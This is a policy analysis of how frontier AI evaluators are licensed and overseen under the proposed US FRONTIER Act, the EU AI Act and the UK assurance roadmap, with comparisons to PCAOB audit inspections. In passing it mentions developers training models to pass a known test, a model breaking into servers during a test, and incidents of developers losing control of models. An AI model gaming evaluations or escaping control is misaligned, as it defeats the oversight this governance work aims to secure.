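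*Fathom Applauds Introduction of the FRONTIER Act* (Fathom, 2026) asks for more tools to make companies close gaps early, "rather than only once a catastrophe is imminent". The criticism is fair, though the bill's emergency power may be broader than it looks. The bill defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk need only be foreseeable and material. A Secretary could therefore argue that any serious risk that exists today is "present". If courts agreed, the emergency power would reach far beyond emergencies. It would be better to give the Under Secretary an ordinary power to order corrections.

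### What an IVO could lose

The Under Secretary would have to revoke an IVO's licence on finding, among other things, that the IVO had lost its independence, departed from its plan in a way that materially impaired its work, let its methods become obsolete, or verified models that did not achieve acceptable mitigation. An IVO can defend itself against the last ground by showing that it identified the problem and recommended adequate corrections, and that the models fell short because the developer did not make them. This defence is one of the bill's best provisions because it gives an IVO a self-interested reason to report problems in writing.

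The bill forbids an IVO to make a knowing misrepresentation but sets no fine for it, since the daily penalties apply only to developers. General federal law on false statements would probably still apply, but under the bill itself an IVO has little to lose except its licence. Suppose the licence is worth $20 million, and a lenient report keeps a client worth $2 million. If detection always led to revocation, leniency would be profitable only when the chance of detection was below 10%. The bill makes revocation mandatory, but only after a finding that the Under Secretary may be reluctant to make if there are too few other IVOs to take over. If only one detected case in four led to revocation, the expected loss on detection would fall to $5 million, and leniency would be profitable up to a 40% chance of detection.

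A licensed IVO would be immune from claims over a catastrophe caused by a model it had assessed. The only exception would be for death or serious physical injury caused by the IVO's wilful misconduct, which the claimant would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Owners of damaged property could not recover anything from the IVO. The bill takes its definition of wilful misconduct from the federal law that protects makers of vaccines and other emergency medical products.

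Some protection is reasonable, because a $1 billion claim would bankrupt any non-profit assessor and insurers might refuse to cover it. But the immunity seems to extend to any degree of carelessness, and perhaps even to a catastrophe that began in the IVO's own test. An IVO would be liable as usual if its test let a model break into one company's servers, but might be immune if the test caused $2 billion of damage. A cap on damages, or compulsory insurance with public backing above a certain amount, would protect small assessors without removing their incentive to take care.

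The bill allows the Under Secretary to require a new assessment at any time to "reproduce or validate" earlier findings, and both the developer and the IVO must keep the report and its supporting material for at least five years. However, the bill does not require the Under Secretary to re-check a regular sample of reports, or the developer to keep the version of the model that the IVO tested. A second IVO might therefore have the first one's notes but be unable to repeat its tests.

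The bill's largest omission is a rule on how IVOs are paid. For the annual audit, it repeats the Illinois bans on financial interests and on payment that depends on the results, but for IVOs it leaves these matters to regulations on conflicts of interest. The Under Secretary would probably write similar bans. It would be harder for regulations to stop developers from choosing their own IVOs, because the bill itself requires each developer to retain one.

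### From the June draft to the July bill

The FRONTIER Act began as part of the Great American AI Act, a 269-page discussion draft that Obernolte and Trahan released on 4 June. FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework* notes that the White House had issued its executive order on frontier models two days earlier, asking developers for early access to new models. The draft proposed compulsory assessment by private bodies instead of the order's voluntary government reviews.

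The draft had a single tier, which required every developer with revenues above $500 million to have a licensed IVO check its compliance and judge whether its safeguards were adequate. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported that these audits would be semi-annual. The July bill makes the compliance audit annual and no longer requires the auditor to be licensed, but it still requires IVO reports on very large developers every six months. A developer with $1 billion in revenue and $2 billion in spending over the three years would thus have moved from a licensed assessor to one that needs no approval.

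The draft also gave the licensing job to CAISI. The *Frequently Asked Questions* from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan says that CAISI receives $15 million a year and that the draft would authorise $100 million. The office's *Section-by-Section Summary* says CAISI could also charge fees to IVOs and large developers. The July bill authorises no money for licensing, and its only fee pays for a register of developers. Unless Congress funds licensing in another bill, the Under Secretary would have to judge highly technical plans with whatever staff the Commerce Department could spare.

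The July bill has no equivalent of the draft's protection for whistleblowers. This is a loss because an employee who knows what the company withheld from its IVO is the person most likely to expose a poor assessment. The bill is stricter in other ways. It includes emergency orders, which the summary of the draft does not mention, and it cuts the time for reporting most incidents from 15 days to 72 hours.

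### Would competition improve the assessors?

The idea behind IVOs comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, who called it "regulatory markets". In their scheme, the government chooses the outcomes and requires companies to buy regulatory services from private regulators that it licenses. These regulators compete for clients by finding cheaper and better ways to reach those outcomes. The FRONTIER Act borrows the licences, the competition and the public standard, but gives IVOs much less power. An IVO could recommend changes to a developer and report it, but could not give it orders.

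Trahan's office argues that private organisations are "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom similarly argues that a single testing method written into law would soon be out of date, while competing verifiers can keep improving theirs. These arguments have some merit. If several IVOs use different tests, a developer cannot train its model to pass one known test, and an error in one IVO's method does not spread to every assessment. Under the bill, an IVO can also lose its licence if its methods become obsolete.

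But an IVO that improved its method would depart from the plan the Under Secretary had approved. Each plan must explain how the IVO will keep its methods current, which leaves some room for change, but a cautious IVO may still wait for permission. Government bodies can also be agile, as CAISI's eventual success with ChatGPT Agent showed.

Fathom also says that verifiers would be accountable for real-world outcomes, but catastrophes would happen far too rarely to guide a market. Suppose there are six very large developers. If careful assessment keeps each developer's yearly chance of catastrophe at 1%, one catastrophe would be expected about every 17 years. If lenient assessment lets that chance rise to 2%, one would be expected about every eight years. It would therefore take decades of data to tell a bad IVO from an unlucky one, while developers would learn within months which IVO was quick,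 cheap and easy to work with. Evidence from credit rating agencies and from vehicle emissions testers in New York suggests that assessors who compete for clients on such terms can become more lenient.

The small number of clients makes this worse. If six developers were split evenly between two IVOs, each IVO would have three clients and could survive losing one. With six IVOs, each would have only one client and could lose all its business by displeasing it. As long as developers choose and pay their IVOs, more competition would therefore make each IVO more dependent on its client.

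Competition could work if the government measured the quality that clients do not pay for. The Under Secretary, who can order further assessments, could have two IVOs examine the same model, or could plant flaws and publish how many each IVO found. This would give IVOs a reason to get better at finding problems and give readers a reason to believe their reports. The bill permits all of this, but its drafters seem to have expected competition to work without it.

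### Rival designs

Anthropic's policy framework of June 2026 calls for assessors to be free to publish and for pooled funding, and raises licensing as a possibility. The FRONTIER Act is weaker on the first two points. The developer publishes the report after making its own redactions, and the IVO has no express right to publish. Pooled funding would remove much of the financial motive for leniency, because a developer could not stop its assessor's pay. If whoever ran the pool also chose the assessor, most of the remaining financial motive would go too. These proposals go against Anthropic's short-term interest, because it would be one of the companies assessed, although a large developer can afford a pool more easily than a small one.

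Dario Amodei prefers the comparison with an aviation agency, which certifies an aircraft before it carries passengers, so the manufacturer has to show that it is safe. Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer can release a model over its IVO's objections unless the Secretary of Commerce acts to stop it. The aviation approach closes the gap that worries Fathom, but it needs a public body with enough expertise to refuse approval, and aviation agencies have delegated much of the checking to manufacturers.

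The American AI Security Act has the government do the reviews instead of private verifiers. No developer would choose or pay its reviewer, which removes the client-pays problem. The obstacle is staffing. If one specialist costs $300,000 a year, CAISI's $15 million would pay for 50 people and nothing else. That is about eight for each of six developers, only slightly more than METR alone has placed inside Anthropic. The $100 million a year in the June draft would pay for more than 50 per developer, so the choice between private and public assessors depends partly on CAISI's budget.

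Government reviewers can be captured too, as can the officials who license private ones. In September, Miranda Bogen and her co-authors warned about capture and regulatory moats, and both concerns apply to the FRONTIER Act. A small non-profit may find it hard to write a plan in which "every element" satisfies the Under Secretary, whereas a large consultancy has staff to do it. The expert panels would draw on a field in which many specialists have worked for a developer or hope to. The bill regulates the independence of IVOs at length but adds no special rules for the Under Secretary or the panels, not even a waiting period like the one in Ohio's bill.

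*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that House Democrats opened an inquiry in November into whether Nvidia holdings associated with the family of the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had influenced his decisions. The inquiry is not a finding of wrongdoing, but it shows why the licences would be more credible with an appointment process outside the Secretary's sole control, or at least a ban on financial interests in the AI industry.

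### State laws and the next Congress

Preemption, the power of a federal law to override state laws, has caused more argument than the licences. For three years, the June draft would have overridden state laws aimed at AI model development. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter against it. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety but judged that its preemption would make it do more harm than good.

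The July bill covers fewer subjects but has no expiry date. It would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in transparency about catastrophic risk, third-party auditing and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Congresswoman Lori Trahan's office names the frontier AI laws of California, New York and Illinois as targets. The bill would leave in place laws that apply to businesses generally, rules for companies that only use AI, and laws protecting children.

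This preemption is wider than the federal duties that would replace state law. Illinois would require an audit of a frontier developer with $600 million in revenue last year and $900 million in AI spending over three years. The FRONTIER Act would not require one, because the company has spent less than $1 billion, but it would still stop Illinois from doing so. State laws that regulate the assessors themselves may be more likely to survive, since the Act preempts only obligations on developers. California could probably continue to register AI auditors, though it could no longer make a developer hire one.

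On 19 November Trahan released a summary of a revised bill that addresses much of this criticism. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that the bill adopts "floor preemption", which would preserve state laws that are more protective than the federal one. She has not released the full text. Lau and colleagues cite a Politico report that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when AI systems help build new models with little human involvement.

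Someone would have to decide which state laws are "more protective", a question that Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) also raises. Illinois covers some developers that the July bill leaves out, but gives auditors weaker access. If courts compared the laws clause by clause, Illinois could keep its wider coverage and auditors could use the stronger federal access rights. If courts compared them as wholes, either law might be judged more protective. The industry objects that a floor preserves the differences between states that a federal law was supposed to end. At a panel on 1 December, Matt Schruers of the trade group CCIA said the real question was whether there is "a harmonized national approach or not" (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

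Obernolte has not signed on to the changes, and Politico reports that Trahan may go ahead without him. When the two released their draft in June, they wrote that AI policy could only be "built to last if it's written by both parties" (quoted in DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act*, 2026).

There is no time left to pass the July version. In September, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that Obernolte hoped for an Energy and Commerce Committee hearing in November and a floor vote on a combined package in December. By 29 November, Broadband Breakfast was treating the bill as a matter for the next Congress, and its coverage of the bill's progress mentions no hearing. H.R. 9925 lapses when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so its supporters will have to introduce a new bill and restart the committee process. Democrats will then control both chambers,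 by at least 259 seats to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. Neither majority is large enough to override a veto, so a version without Obernolte would still need President Trump's signature or a good many Republican votes.

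## The European Union and the United Kingdom: expert panels, appointed evaluators and accreditation

The European Union already requires something like the FRONTIER Act's proposed licence, but not for people who test frontier models. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, an organisation needs a member state's authorisation to certify certain high-risk AI products, such as medical devices that contain AI. An outside evaluator of a general-purpose model needs no such permission. The European Commission can test those models itself or appoint experts to do so, and developers hire other evaluators under a voluntary code. The United Kingdom has no comparable statute, but it has a public institute that tests frontier models and a plan to turn private AI assessment into a profession.

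| Assessor in the EU | What it examines | Who chooses it | Who can remove it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notified body | Some high-risk AI systems | The developer, from those that member states have authorised | The member state's notifying authority or, if that fails to act, the Commission |
| Commission-appointed expert | General-purpose models | The Commission | The Commission |
| External evaluator under the Code of Practice | General-purpose models with systemic risk | The developer | The developer |

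### Notified bodies for high-risk products

To become a notified body under the AI Act, an organisation applies to the notifying authority of the country where it is established. It must show that it has competent staff, liability insurance, and independence from the developers it will assess and from their competitors. It may not sell consultancy that could compromise that independence. If the authority is satisfied, it notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if a national accreditation body has certified the applicant's competence, and two months if the application rests on other documents.

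A notified body must give the authority its files on request, including documents it received from developers. If the authority has good reason to think that the body no longer meets the requirements, it must investigate, and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the authorisation. The authority must also order the body to suspend or withdraw any certificates it should not have issued. Because a certificate from one country is valid throughout the EU, a single lenient authority can weaken the whole system, as Europe learned with medical devices. The Act therefore lets the Commission investigate a notified body and remove it if the member state will not.

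Relatively few AI systems will go through this process. For most high-risk uses, such as screening job applicants, the developer checks its own compliance. A developer of a biometric system can do the same if it follows the official European standards in full, but otherwise needs a notified body. The notified bodies that already assess medical devices also assess the AI in them.

The rules on admitting notified bodies have applied since August 2025, but amendments in 2026 postponed the duties that would give those bodies work. Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for most high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027. An organisation authorised on the first possible day could wait 28 months before the Act obliged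 any developer to use it. The delay gives the authorities time to vet applicants properly, but it makes hiring specialists financially risky. Nobody will be able to judge until at least 2028 how readily the authorities withdraw authorisation over a poor AI assessment.

### The Commission's power to appoint evaluators

The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. Its powers are greatest over models with "systemic risk". The AI Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations belongs in this category. That threshold is a tenth of the one in Illinois and in the FRONTIER Act.

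According to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*, the AI Office can evaluate a model if the developer's documents do not settle whether it has complied, or if the office's scientific panel raises an alert about systemic risk. Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), the developer may have to provide, among other things, source code, model weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) and every level of access that its own employees have. This access is broader than METR's at Anthropic, which excludes model architecture. The Commission can also make the developer switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are testing.

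The Commission can do this work with its own staff or appoint independent experts. It can find experts through an open call, keep a standing list of them, use ordinary public procurement, or appoint members of the scientific panel directly. Before an appointment, it must consider whether the expert shares owners, managers, staff or resources with any AI developer. It must also consider the expert's contracts with developers over at least the previous 12 months and any earlier appointments by the Commission.

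The look-back on contracts could narrow the choice of evaluators considerably. Suppose an evaluator earns €2 million a year from developers and the Commission offers it €500,000 for one evaluation. To apply with a clean record, the evaluator would first have to give up a year of that income. The regulation doesn't automatically bar evaluators with recent contracts, so the Commission could still appoint such a firm, but the developer would then have obvious grounds to object. Non-profits are affected too. If Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI end in March 2027, the Commission would have to take that contract into account until March 2028.

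A developer can formally object to an expert it considers unqualified or insufficiently independent. The Commission may then end the appointment, but only if the objection "manifestly and unequivocally" proves that the expert is unqualified or not independent enough. The Commission may also dismiss an expert whose independence has come into serious doubt or whose security is inadequate. The regulation does not list careless work as a separate ground for dismissal. Careless work could still show that an expert lacks the required diligence, but only the developer has an express procedure for raising this, and it is unlikely to complain about an expert who missed something.

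Even so, the developer does not choose the expert and cannot end the contract, so F, the value of keeping the client, is small unless the expert hopes to work for the developer later. The regulation leaves a gap here because it requires independence only until the appointment ends, so an expert could join the developer days after finishing an evaluation.

### The scientific panel and its alerts

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) created a scientific panel of up to 60 experts who serve renewable two-year terms. Members advise the AI Office on risks, evaluation methods and which models belong in the systemic-risk category. They can also help national authorities.

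The regulation calls for one to three panel members from each EU country and from Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway, provided that suitable people apply. At least four-fifths of the panel must come from these countries. Zenner (2025), in *Europe's Advanced AI Strategy Depends on a Scientific Panel*, doubted that each small country had an expert on advanced AI and argued that the panel needed people who had tested frontier models from outside the leading companies. Zenner, who works for a member of the European Parliament, blamed the quotas on pressure from member states.

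The result is better than he feared. The European Commission's *AI Scientific Panel* page lists 60 members, 49 of them from the EU, Iceland and Norway. Every EU country has at least one member. The remaining 11 include Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian pioneer of modern AI, and Miles Brundage, lead author of *Frontier AI Auditing*. Marius Hobbhahn, a co-founder of Apollo Research, has one of the German seats.

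During their term, members may not be employed by an AI developer or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare any interest that could reasonably appear to compromise them, including relevant interests of close family, and the Commission publishes the declarations. The rules were contentious. Bertuzzi (2025) reports in *AI model providers see EU Commission finalize panel of scientific experts* that the Commission significantly changed the conflict-of-interest terms between the draft and the final version.

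The regulation refers to an expert's own contracts and does not settle whether a contract between a developer and the expert's employer counts. Apollo signed such a contract with OpenAI on 16 November, five months after the Commission appointed the panel. It seems the expert should at least list the contract in an updated declaration. The Commission could also keep the expert off any task that concerns OpenAI, since it must consider conflicts of interest when it assigns work.

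The Irish Council for Civil Liberties (ICCL) takes a much stricter view in *The hazard of industry influence on the independent scientific panel*. It argues that AI companies have spent years funding think tanks and academics, and that the Commission cannot manage the resulting conflicts of interest one by one. It adds that developers could get decisions overturned in court if the panel was not visibly impartial. The legal risk is real, but excluding everyone with some tie to the industry would remove many of the people Zenner wanted. The panel has 60 members, so the Commission can keep those with conflicts off particular cases.

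The panel can send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a reasoned warning that a model poses a concrete risk at EU level or should count as a model with systemic risk. Members can prepare an alert on their own initiative, but a majority of the panel must approve it, or 31 members when every seat is filled. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether to demand information, evaluate the model or require corrective measures. If it chooses none of these, it closes the alert, and the regulation doesn't require it to publish its reasons.

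Getting confidential evidence for an alert is difficult. The member leading the work, called the rapporteur, needs the support of a third of the panel to ask for a developer's documents. The AI Office then has two weeks to decide whether the request is necessary and proportionate. If it agrees and the Commission obtains the documents, only the rapporteur and the other members assigned to the task, normally two, may read them. So at least 28 of the 31 members who vote for an alert would have to trust their colleagues' judgement of evidence they had not seen themselves. The regulation provides fees only for tasks the AI Office has requested, so members receive no fee for an alert they prepare on their own initiative.

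Some of these restrictions are reasonable, since a leak could expose trade secrets or help an attacker, but they make the alert slow. The AI Office alone can take four weeks to handle a request for documents and the alert that follows, not counting the time the developer takes to answer and the panel takes to discuss the matter. The alert is better suited to a risk that builds up over months than to an incident like the Hugging Face break-in.

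### Evaluators that developers hire

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to evaluate them, but not to use outside evaluators. The request for outside evaluation comes from the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary code that gives developers a recognised way to show that they comply with the Act. According to *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026), Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI had signed the Code by July 2026, while Meta had not. xAI accepted only the safety chapter. Developers that haven't signed must still comply with the Act, but they can try to show this in another way.

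The Code asks signatories to have qualified independent evaluators assess each model for systemic risk. According to the Future of Life Institute's summary, *Indicator Pre deployment External Safety Testing* (2025), qualified evaluators need relevant technical expertise, academic or professional, and must follow strict rules on security and confidentiality. The developer must give them adequate access, which can include the model's internal signals, the reasoning it writes out before answering, and the version with the fewest safeguards. Without that version, an evaluator may learn only that the safeguards worked against the attacks it tried.

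A developer may do without an outside evaluator if the model is already proven to be about as safe as another model, or safer, or if the developer has made reasonable efforts and found nobody suitable. The developer makes the safety comparison itself, usually from its own tests, so a mistake in those tests can also remove the outsider who might have found it. The Code's example of reasonable efforts is a public call open for 20 business days. Four weeks is not long for a small non-profit to free up staff, and a developer that offers poor terms could easily receive no suitable applications.

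No public body approves the evaluator beforehand. The developer explains its choice of evaluator, or its reason for not having one, in a model report that it sends to the AI Office. The office can question that explanation, and in a serious case it could treat the developer's own assessment as inadequate. These measures apply only to the developer. The office has no list of approved evaluators from which it could remove a bad one, so that evaluator can keep working for other clients.

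The office has been trying to make the criteria more precise. In June 2026, almost a year after the Code appeared, the European Commission's *Call for participants* (2026) invited experts to a workshop on the independence and qualifications of evaluators whom developers hire. The notice expressly distinguishes these evaluators from the panel and from Commission-appointed experts. A firm that met the future criteria would still not have a licence unless the EU created one.

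### The first months of enforcement

The Commission's power to enforce these rules on general-purpose models began on 2 August 2026. The Commission had already announced the panel's appointment on 1 June, in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (European Commission, 2026). The panel has since nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as chair and Nicolas Moës as vice-chair. On 9 October it held a special meeting on incidents in which developers lost control of models, on how far people can monitor models, and on AI that improves itself. The European Commission page on the panel, last updated on 5 November, mentions no qualified alert, but there may have been one, since the rules do not clearly require the Commission to announce it.

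Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, became the AI Office's Lead Scientific Adviser, as reported in Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules*. He is also listed as a panel member. If he holds both positions, he advises the office from within while sitting on the external body that is supposed to warn it. The regulation contains careful safeguards against ties to developers but few against ties to the Commission.

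The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within weeks. *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* (Mätzler) dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mätzler's date is probably more reliable because his firm represents developers. *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures* (Borak, 2026) had already reported on 26 August that more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia had received them.

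Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, says in TVN24's *Unia Europejska chce zaostrzyć nadzór nad sztuczną inteligencją* that the Commission sent questions on safety to about ten companies with the most advanced models, and questions on copyright and training data to about 20. She said the recipients included OpenAI and Anthropic. The safety questions covered independent external evaluation, and the Commission enclosed guidance on conducting it. A developer that ignores a request or gives a misleading answer risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million. For the first time, a public authority can compel the leading developers to explain which evaluators they hire and on what terms.

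The Commission has been more cautious with its stronger powers. On 11 September, two months after the Hugging Face break-in, its spokesman Thomas Regnier said that developers should "get their house in order" and warned that the Commission could evaluate, restrict or even recall models (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*). Mondaq still describes model evaluations as an expected step, and gives no example of one or of an expert appointed to conduct one. The Commission calls technical discussions with developers its "first tool of choice". These discussions may well get answers faster than a formal evaluation, but they leave the AI Office relying on what developers tell it.

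### The British roadmap

The UK's plan for private assessors is the *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, which the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) published in September 2025. "Assurance" is the British term that covers evaluation, verification and audit. The roadmap covers all kinds of AI, including ordinary business software, so frontier models are only a small part of it.

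DSIT weighed three ways to raise quality, which ICAEW's *Trusted AI assurance roadmap outlines three quality assurance models* (2025) set out for accountants:

- certify or register individual professionals, as many countries do with accountants;
- certify the process that an assessor follows, whoever carries it out;
- accredit whole firms as competent to do a defined kind of assessment.

The department chose to start with individuals. According to Burges Salmon's *Trusted third party AI assurance DSIT roadmap*, the department regards the other two as longer-term goals and wants to raise quality gradually without too much bureaucracy. The roadmap's account of the market also supports starting with individuals, because assessors told the government that skills were in short supply and that it was difficult to keep pace with AI.

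One practical reason for this order is that an accreditation body needs a written standard to check a firm against, and most kinds of AI assessment have none. One exception is ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how an organisation manages its AI. UKAS, the national accreditation body, is developing a scheme to accredit the firms that certify companies against it. To be certified, a company must show that it has policies, responsible staff and regular reviews, but it does not have to show that its model cannot help someone build a weapon.

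Certifying individuals would do little about financial incentives, however. An assessment firm decides which clients to take, what its report includes and whether to publish it, and a certified employee may have no say in these decisions. Losing a voluntary certificate would also matter little, since the person could go on working without it. For frontier AI, a test of individual knowledge would probably identify persistent evaluators no better than the written plans in the FRONTIER Act.

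Progress so far consists mostly of committees and drafts. BCS's *Government launches new consortium to build trust in AI* describes a consortium that will write a voluntary code of ethics and a skills framework, and will map what information assessors need from the companies they assess. This mapping could help most with frontier AI, where access is often poor. BCS, the professional institute for computing, leads the work on the new profession. According to techUK's *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute contribute to innovation and measurement, while techUK leads an industry advisory group. techUK is the technology industry's trade association, so the companies that assessors will examine have a collective say in setting the profession's rules.

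The government also wants the AI assurance market to grow. It estimates that AI assurance added £1.01 billion to the economy in 2024 and could add £18.8 billion by 2035, which would require growth of about 30% a year for 11 years. This aim may make it reluctant to exclude many firms from the market.

### The case for a public assessor

The AI Security Institute (AISI) tests frontier models itself. It belongs to DSIT and has no statute of its own, so ministers decide its budget and priorities. Parliamentary committees can question those ministers, and the National Audit Office can examine how the institute spends public money, but none of them routinely repeats its tests. The public also has to trust much of AISI's work without being able to check it, because much of what the institute learns is too sensitive to publish in full. A detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon,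 for example, would be dangerous.

AISI avoids the client-pays problem, as would the government reviewers in the American AI Security Act. A government body can also use classified intelligence, such as what a hostile state is trying to build, which most private assessors never see. And because it tests models from several developers, it can warn one company about a weakness it found in another's product.

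But AISI, like METR, depends on access that developers give voluntarily. A company that disliked its findings could give it less time with the next model, or only an older version of it. So AISI's F, though lower than a commercial firm's, is not zero. The AI Office is in a better position because it can demand access and fine a developer that refuses.

Political pressure is the other danger. The ministerial statement that launched the UK's assurance roadmap, *Roadmap to trusted third-party AI assurance* (UK Parliament, 2025), presents the roadmap as a way to make Britain the most attractive home for businesses adopting AI. The department that issued the statement is also responsible for AISI. A minister seeking a developer's investment could influence AISI's work without ordering anyone to change a result, by moving staff to another project or delaying publication until after a launch. A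 private assessor with several sources of income is less exposed to this pressure.

The Commission's power to appoint experts can avoid some of these problems. It lets a public body choose and pay the evaluator and compel access, while using expertise from outside government. Experts who want further appointments have a reason to please the Commission, but the 2026 regulation at least requires it to consider earlier appointments. Britain could adopt much of this model by giving AISI a statutory right of access and letting someone outside DSIT choose experts to repeat a sample of AISI's tests. The EU already has the legal powers, and its more urgent task is to carry out an evaluation.

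## Financial auditors and credit rating agencies in the United States

An accounting firm needs a federal overseer's permission to audit an American public company, and the overseer re-examines a sample of the firm's audits. Credit rating agencies, which judge how likely borrowers are to repay their debts, face looser rules. They register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of securities markets, but the law forbids the SEC to tell them how to rate. Both trades use the client-pays model, and both have been under federal oversight long enough for researchers to measure some of its effects.

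### From peer review to a public overseer

The energy company Enron went bankrupt in December 2001, weeks after admitting that it had overstated several years of profits. Its auditor, Arthur Andersen, had approved the accounts. Enron had paid Andersen $52 million in 2000, more than half of it for services other than the audit. This was about 0.6% of Andersen's worldwide revenue, so the firm could have afforded to lose the client, but the Houston office that did the audit would have found it much harder. In the inequality F > p × L, F can therefore be small for a firm but very large for the people who write its report.

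Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2015) explain in *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* that when Enron collapsed in 2001, audit firms inspected each other and the profession paid for it. A firm that was hard on a rival could expect the same treatment in its own review. Even the largest firms were reviewed only once every three years. Deloitte reviewed Andersen, Enron's auditor, in late 2001 and gave it a clean report around the time of the collapse.

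Congress responded in July 2002 with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). The Act also changed the terms of the client-pays model. A committee of independent directors, rather than the managers who prepare the accounts, now chooses and pays the auditor. The auditor may not sell most kinds of consulting to a company it audits. The lead audit partner must leave each client after five years, and members of the audit team generally have to wait a year before taking a senior finance job at the client.

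### How the PCAOB works

To register, a firm gives the PCAOB details of its clients, staff and disciplinary history and pays a fee. The board can refuse an application, and it publishes a list of its refusals. The statute calls this registration, but it works as a licence because the board can revoke it, which would force the firm to give up its public-company clients. The entry test is undemanding. States already examine and license individual accountants, and the board relies mainly on inspecting firms after they start work.

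The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) writes the auditing standards, which bind firms only once the SEC has approved them. The process can be slow. The board adopted a new standard on firms' quality control in 2024, but CPA Practice Advisor (2026) reported the SEC's final approval only in November 2026. In between, a new set of board members reconsidered parts of the standard. Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules* reports that they proposed dropping requirements, including one that the largest firms employ an outside expert to evaluate their quality control.

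Most of the board's staff work on inspections. Each year the board inspects firms with more than 100 public clients, and it inspects smaller firms at least every three years. It inspects only six firms annually, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026). Under the statute, as published on Justia, the board can change this schedule by rule, and the SEC can request a special inspection at any time. According to an older PCAOB speech, *Seeing Through the Regulatory Looking Glass*, the board usually inspected more than 160 auditors of public companies a year, with visits to about 30 countries.

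PCAOB's *2026 Inspection Procedures* sets out the steps. Inspectors pick some of a firm's audits because they look risky and others at random, and the firm has no say in the choice. They read the audit team's working papers and interview its members. If they suspect a deficiency, they discuss it with the firm and then put it in writing, and the firm can reply in writing. The board then decides what goes into the inspection report, which has four parts:

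- Part I.A covers audits in which the firm did not have enough evidence for its opinion;
- Part I.B covers other breaches of auditing standards and rules;
- Part I.C covers apparent breaches of the rules on independence;
- Part II covers criticisms of the firm's quality control, which the law keeps confidential at first.

The report identifies each client only by a letter and usually its industry. Part II, which contains criticisms of the audit firm, becomes public only if the firm fails to satisfy the board within 12 months. The threat of publication gives the firm a strong reason to fix its problems quickly, but companies may hire it during that year without knowing what the inspectors found. Gipper and colleagues note that all four of the largest firms received some of these criticisms after their first, limited inspections in 2003.

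Inspectors work from the auditor's files and the client's public disclosures. They have no direct access to the client's managers or books, so they can often tell that an auditor had too little evidence but not whether the accounts were wrong. A regulator that read an AI auditor's files without access to the model would face the same limit.

A deficiency in an inspection report carries no penalty in itself. Inspectors refer serious cases to the enforcement division of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, and the board can fine firms and individuals, bar people from the profession and revoke a firm's registration. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act capped fines on firms at $15 million for reckless or intentional misconduct, and the cap has since risen with inflation. Disciplinary cases normally stay confidential until they end, so investors may rely on an auditor for years without knowing that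 the board has charged it. An appeal to the SEC also suspends the penalty.

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) gets most of its money from a compulsory fee on public companies and brokers, so auditors cannot cut its funding by withholding payment. The SEC can, because it approves the board's budget each year. It also appoints the board's members. The PCAOB's *Strategic Plan and Annual Budget* lists two advisory bodies, the Investor Advisory Group and the Standards and Emerging Issues Advisory Group, which met in the spring of 2026 to discuss the board's new strategy. The board listens to their advice but need not follow it. Cohn's *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices* (2026) reports that the board planned in August to close its Office of the Investor Advocate, which would make the Investor Advisory Group more important.

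### What inspections changed

Gipper and colleagues tested whether investors trusted company accounts more once the inspections began. They compared how far a share price moved in the three days around an earnings announcement with how far the earnings differed from analysts' forecasts. If investors trust the figures more, the same surprise should move the price more. After the board began inspecting the large auditors, an earnings surprise of a given size moved share prices almost 20% more than before.

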